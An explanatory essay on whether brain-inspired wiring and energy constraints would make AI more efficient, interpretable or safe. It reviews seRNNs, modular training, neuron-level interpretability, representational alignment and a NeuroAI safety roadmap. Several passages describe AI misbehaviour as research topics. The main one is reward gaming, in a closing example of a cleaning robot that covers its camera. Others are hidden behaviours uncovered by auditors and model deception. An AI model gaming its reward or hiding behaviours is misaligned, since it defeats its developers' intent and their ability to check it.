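Animals have to live within their energy supply, but a rich AI developer can buy more. If extra computing reliably improves a general method, developers have little reason to accept a constraint just because brains evolved under it. For example, recurrent networks resemble the brain's loops more closely than transformers do, yet transformers overtook them in language, partly because their design makes good use of graphics processors. Chiel and colleagues observe that because computing is cheap, the industry also has little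 motivation to reduce its need for training data.

Zador and colleagues reply that scaling has never produced a new architecture by itself. Convolutional networks, for example, came from studies of the visual cortex, and companies scaled them up later. This is a fair point about where ideas come from, but those networks succeeded because they worked well on the available hardware. Zador and colleagues also accept that scaling may well bring further gains.

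I expect the objection to defeat the claim that capable AI needs a brain's energy limits, but not the claim that efficiency is useful. Even a company with its own power station could do twice as much computing if each calculation took half the energy. Large language models already use mixtures of experts and low-precision weights to save resources. Brain-inspired constraints would have to improve on existing methods, but Cook and colleagues compared their model with simpler versions of itself, not with the best efficient language models.

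### Did general intelligence need global loops?

In their 2023 primer, Achterberg and colleagues predicted that domain-general cognition would ultimately need global recurrent loops. Leading models now prove research-level theorems, pass professional exams, and write and debug software, and most of the industry still relies on transformers, which pass signals forwards through their layers. The prediction therefore looks much weaker than it did in 2023, although some of the best models could contain internal loops, since companies don't publish their full designs.

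One possible defence is that models which reason in text already have a global loop. They write an intermediate step, read it back, and use it to produce the next one, so a result from the last layer returns to the first. This loop serves some of the functions of the Multiple Demand system described in the primer, since a conclusion reached at one moment can influence everything the model computes afterwards. But each word-piece, chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, conveys only about 17 bits at most, while a loop in the brain can carry the activity of many neurons at once.

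The defence also changes the prediction, because language models were already reading their own output in 2023, and Achterberg and colleagues still thought global loops were missing. Since then, the main change is that developers train models to reason using long stretches of their own text. The success of these models supports the idea that hard problems require repeated processing, but counts against the idea that engineers would need a new brain-like circuit to provide it.

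The primer was more accurate about skills such as learning from examples in a prompt. Achterberg and colleagues expected these to keep improving "purely by scaling existing architectures", but had doubts about flexible control across a whole network. Physical tasks still support those doubts better. In April 2026, Zador and colleagues wrote that no existing system could make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, although that may be due to limits in robot bodies and training data as much as to missing loops.

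### Testing the idea at scale

All of the seRNN experiments use networks far smaller than current language models. The 312-unit networks of Shakiba and colleagues, for example, can have at most about 97,000 recurrent connections, while large transformers have billions of parameters.

Scaling up would require new design decisions as well as more computing power. The computation needed to calculate communicability exactly grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so a network with 100 times as many units would need about a million times as much. The distance term needs far less computation, but a transformer has no single table of recurrent weights to apply it to, and somebody would have to decide where its units belong in space.

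Applying the constraint between chips may be more promising. Large models already run across many processors, and sending data from one to another takes time and energy. A penalty on that traffic could encourage a model to keep most of its communication within each chip, with a few long-distance links where the task needs them. The distances would be physical, and an engineer could measure any energy saved with a power meter.

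## Would brain-like constraints make AI easier to understand or safer?

Achterberg does not seem to have publicly claimed that brain-like constraints would make AI safe. His 2023 primer does not discuss safety. His University of Oxford staff profile, *Jascha Achterberg*, mentions "efficient and robust" computation in brains, AI models and chips. Robustness matters for safety, but the profile links it to computation spread over many parts, not to an AI's goals.

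Achterberg comes closest to discussing safety in the primer's discussion of global loops, where he and his colleagues noted that models had a poor grasp of everyday physics and that researchers relied instead on human feedback during training. Their point was about ability, but developers also use human feedback to make models behave well, and a better understanding of the world would replace only part of that feedback. A household robot that understands physics can predict that a vase will break if it falls, but it still has to learn from people that they would mind.

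Of the researchers who argue that brain-like constraints could make AI safer, some hope the resulting networks will be easier to understand, and others hope they will think more like people.

### Can people read a network that pays for its wiring?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends modular, sparse and spatially embedded models because they should be easier to interpret, and it cites Achterberg's seRNN as an example. This is the most direct link between his work and AI safety. The paper argues that interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, might reveal problems that testers haven't thought to check for and might show whether a false answer came from ignorance or deception.

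Their reasoning is plausible. In parts of the brain, neurons that respond to similar things sit close together, so a researcher who understands one neuron can make a good guess about its neighbours. The seRNN's units were arranged similarly.

However, those units also had mixed selectivity. If a unit becomes active both when the goal is at the top left and when a move to the right is available, its activity alone doesn't show which of the two it is responding to, so an investigator has to look at many units together. Some mixing is unavoidable in the maze task, because the network has to combine the goal with the available moves. A unit that mixed two unrelated subjects would be more worrying.

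Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tested more directly whether wiring costs make networks readable. They started from a difference between brains and ordinary networks. If someone swaps two units in the same layer of an ordinary network, along with their connections, the network gives the same answers and incurs the same penalty. Training therefore has no reason to put related units together. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, places the units on a plane, with one row for each layer, and minimises a familiar sum:

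total loss = prediction error + λ × Σ(length × |weight|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The full version adds a similar penalty for each unit's bias, a constant that shifts its activity, but has no communicability term. Every few hundred training steps, the program swaps units within a layer wherever that shortens the wiring, because gradual changes to the weights can leave some long connections in place.

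One network had to compute two formulas, one from inputs 2 and 4 and the other from inputs 1 and 3. It split into two separate parts, visible in a drawing of its connections. Another network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and ended up with only six useful hidden units. The researchers could delete its connections one at a time and see what went wrong. On a similar problem with two formulas, the plain penalty without the distance term produced a sparse network that was not modular, so the distance term contributed something.

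The method had little effect on accuracy, which fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on handwritten digits and stayed at 100% on three other tasks. The error rose about eightfold on one formula task and about elevenfold on another, though from a very low level.

Seeing a network's modules does not by itself explain how they work together. A network trained to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours developed three visible modules, which Liu and colleagues compared to voters whose majority decides the answer. When they removed any one module, accuracy dropped from 100% to between 15% and 34%. In a majority vote, two voters who agree would still win without the third, so the modules must depend on one another more than the comparison suggests.

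Mixed coding also persisted under the wiring penalty in a small transformer that had to infer the slope of a line from an example. No single unit encoded the slope exactly, but pairs of units encoded it jointly. Retraining could also change the wiring. In the clock task, random changes of around a millionth to the starting weights produced quite different later layers, so investigators might have to recheck their explanation after every training run.

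Liu and colleagues judged readability largely by eye, and each of their networks took at most two hours to train on an ordinary processor. They say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger problems.

### Ordinary models became more readable anyway

Researchers have recently found that large models trained without a wiring penalty are easier to interpret than most of the field had thought. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues reported estimates that between 0% and 35% of the units in a language model respond to a single concept. The leading explanation for the rest was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units represents unrelated concepts in the same unit. Researchers often trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

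In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model that supplied the field's classic examples. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main function, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

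Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by looking at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

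Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). They report that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model.

Even if every neuron is readable, an investigator has to follow a great many at once. In the forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word-piece to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

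This weakens the case for using wiring penalties to get readable units, since ordinary models already seem to have many. The penalties might be more useful for reducing the number of units and connections an investigator has to trace. They did that in Liu and colleagues' small networks, but a large language model would be a much more important test.

### Would a more human-like AI share our goals?

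The other hope is that an AI that represents the world as people do will also behave as they want. Representational alignment is the degree of similarity between two systems' internal representations. Achterberg is one of 33 contributors to a survey of it, *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023).

A common way to measure it is to show two systems the same items and record how differently each system responds to the two items in every pair. Each system's results form a table called a dissimilarity matrix, and researchers check how well the two matrices agree. Suppose researchers show a person and two models photographs of a dog, a wolf and a car. In this invented example, 0 means a system responds identically to both pictures in a pair, and 1 means its responses are completely different.

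| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and car | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dog and car | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so their rank correlation is 1. Model B's correlation with the person is −0.5. If the dog and the car were both in a street and the wolf was in snow, Model B may be sorting the pictures by background. The comparison doesn't require matching individual neurons with individual units. Researchers have used it to compare electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people.

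Model A's perfect score still doesn't show how it would act toward a wolf. The matrix records which things a system treats as similar, not which outcomes it pursues. A vet and a poacher, for example, probably sort animals in much the same way, even though their aims differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that similar representations neither guarantee similar outputs nor are necessary for them.

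Human-like representations don't reliably improve performance either. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) found that models whose representations were very similar to people's, or very different from them, learned from a few examples better than models in between.

Representational alignment could still help with safety indirectly. A model may behave well in a limited test and badly elsewhere, so evidence from inside the model is useful. Researchers have already made language models more honest by finding and strengthening patterns of activity related to honesty. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that human-like representations might make such interventions easier, but warn that developers would have to choose which humans a model should resemble.

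The survey, which Achterberg helped to write, is less favourable to his main idea than one might expect. It lists energy demands among the influences that may shape a brain's representations without being essential to the computation. Two systems could therefore have similar representations because both have to save energy, even if they compute different things.

A wiring limit also cannot supply good goals. In the seRNN's training formula, the task error determines what the network learns to do, and the wiring penalty only affects how it does it. A researcher could keep the same penalty but reward the network for choosing the move that ends farther from the goal.

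### The NeuroAI roadmap for safety

Mineault and colleagues give the fullest account of how neuroscience might make AI safer. They group the possible benefits into three categories that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2018. Robustness means handling unexpected inputs safely, specification means getting a system to do what people intend, and assurance means being able to check that it works as it should. They describe seven routes to these benefits, some of which are meant to provide all three by simulating a brain or mind.

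| Route | Main benefit sought |
|---|---|
| Model the senses in detail and copy what makes them reliable | Robustness |
| Simulate a brain and body using recordings of activity and behaviour | Simulation |
| Simulate a brain from detailed maps of its cells and connections | Simulation |
| Build larger and better models of human reasoning | Simulation, assurance |
| Train AI partly on brain data | Specification, robustness |
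| Work out which goals and rewards shape the brain's learning | Specification |
| Use methods from neuroscience to study AI's internal workings | Assurance |

In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a co-author illustrates the robustness problem with an image classifier that correctly recognised a chihuahua, then confidently called it a microwave after someone added noise too faint for a person to notice. Such noise doesn't fool people, and if researchers knew why, they might be able to build the same resilience into AI.

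None of the seven routes depends on limits on energy or wiring. A detailed simulation would reproduce a brain's connections, but it wouldn't have to penalize the model for having them. Spatially embedded networks appear only as one suggestion under the interpretability route, alongside sparse and modular networks.

Mineault and colleagues have serious doubts about their own proposals. Many different goals could explain the same brain activity, so it is hard to identify the ones a brain learns from. One of the most promising methods for inferring them from behaviour works only in very simple settings. AI interpretability may already have absorbed many of the insights of neuroscience, although they think plenty of other ideas remain unused. Some of the best tools in neuroscience apply to recurrent networks and have no clear use in transformers.

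Progress in neuroscience may also be too slow. The number of neurons researchers can record with electrodes doubles about every 5.2 years, while Mineault and colleagues put the doubling time for AI computing at 6 to 10 months. At those rates, AI computing would grow about 75 to 1,350 times in the time it takes electrode recordings to double. The number of neurons recorded with imaging doubles every 1.6 years, which is faster than with electrodes but still slower than AI computing.

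The 2026 work on neurons is progress in interpretability, and it fits the suspicion that this field can now advance without much help from brain research. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off, which neuroscientists can also do in living brains. But they also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another, which is possible only in an artificial network.

### Could a brain-like AI be more dangerous?

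Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two parts. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, one part learns from experience, much as an artificial network does. The other, which Byrnes calls the steering subsystem, is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. He places it in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

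The learning part could learn almost anything, so copying it alone is risky. Engineers who reproduced the cortex's ability to learn and plan, but not the drives behind human kindness, could end up with a very capable system that had no concern for people. Byrnes wants researchers to find the drives behind our social and moral intuitions, edit them, and build them into advanced AI. Achterberg's work mostly concerns the learning part. The Multiple Demand system helps a person reach a goal, and the need to limit wiring may explain how it is organised, but neither explains why the person has that goal.

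Human drives are not safe either. People with ordinary brains lie, fight wars and favour their own group. Mineault and colleagues reply that engineers should copy only selected features, such as reliable perception, cooperation and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want. That is sensible, but the good and bad features may be hard to separate, since the theory of mind a nurse uses to comfort a patient also helps a swindler choose a victim.

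Making AI more efficient also has risks. Mineault and colleagues prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do. Achterberg's research doesn't fit that preference well, because its main aims are flexible problem-solving and cheaper computing. If the energy savings turn out to be large, developers could use them to run more safety tests or to train more powerful models, and cheaper computing gives them no particular reason to choose the tests.

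I think the most serious objection is that wiring limits don't stop a model from gaming its training, or earning a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They might even make the problem worse. For example, a cleaning robot might earn its reward whenever its camera detects no dirt. Covering the camera probably takes a simpler circuit than cleaning the house, so a penalty on connections would favour the cheat. Modular wiring might make the cheat easier for an investigator to find, but the developers would still have to correct the reward.
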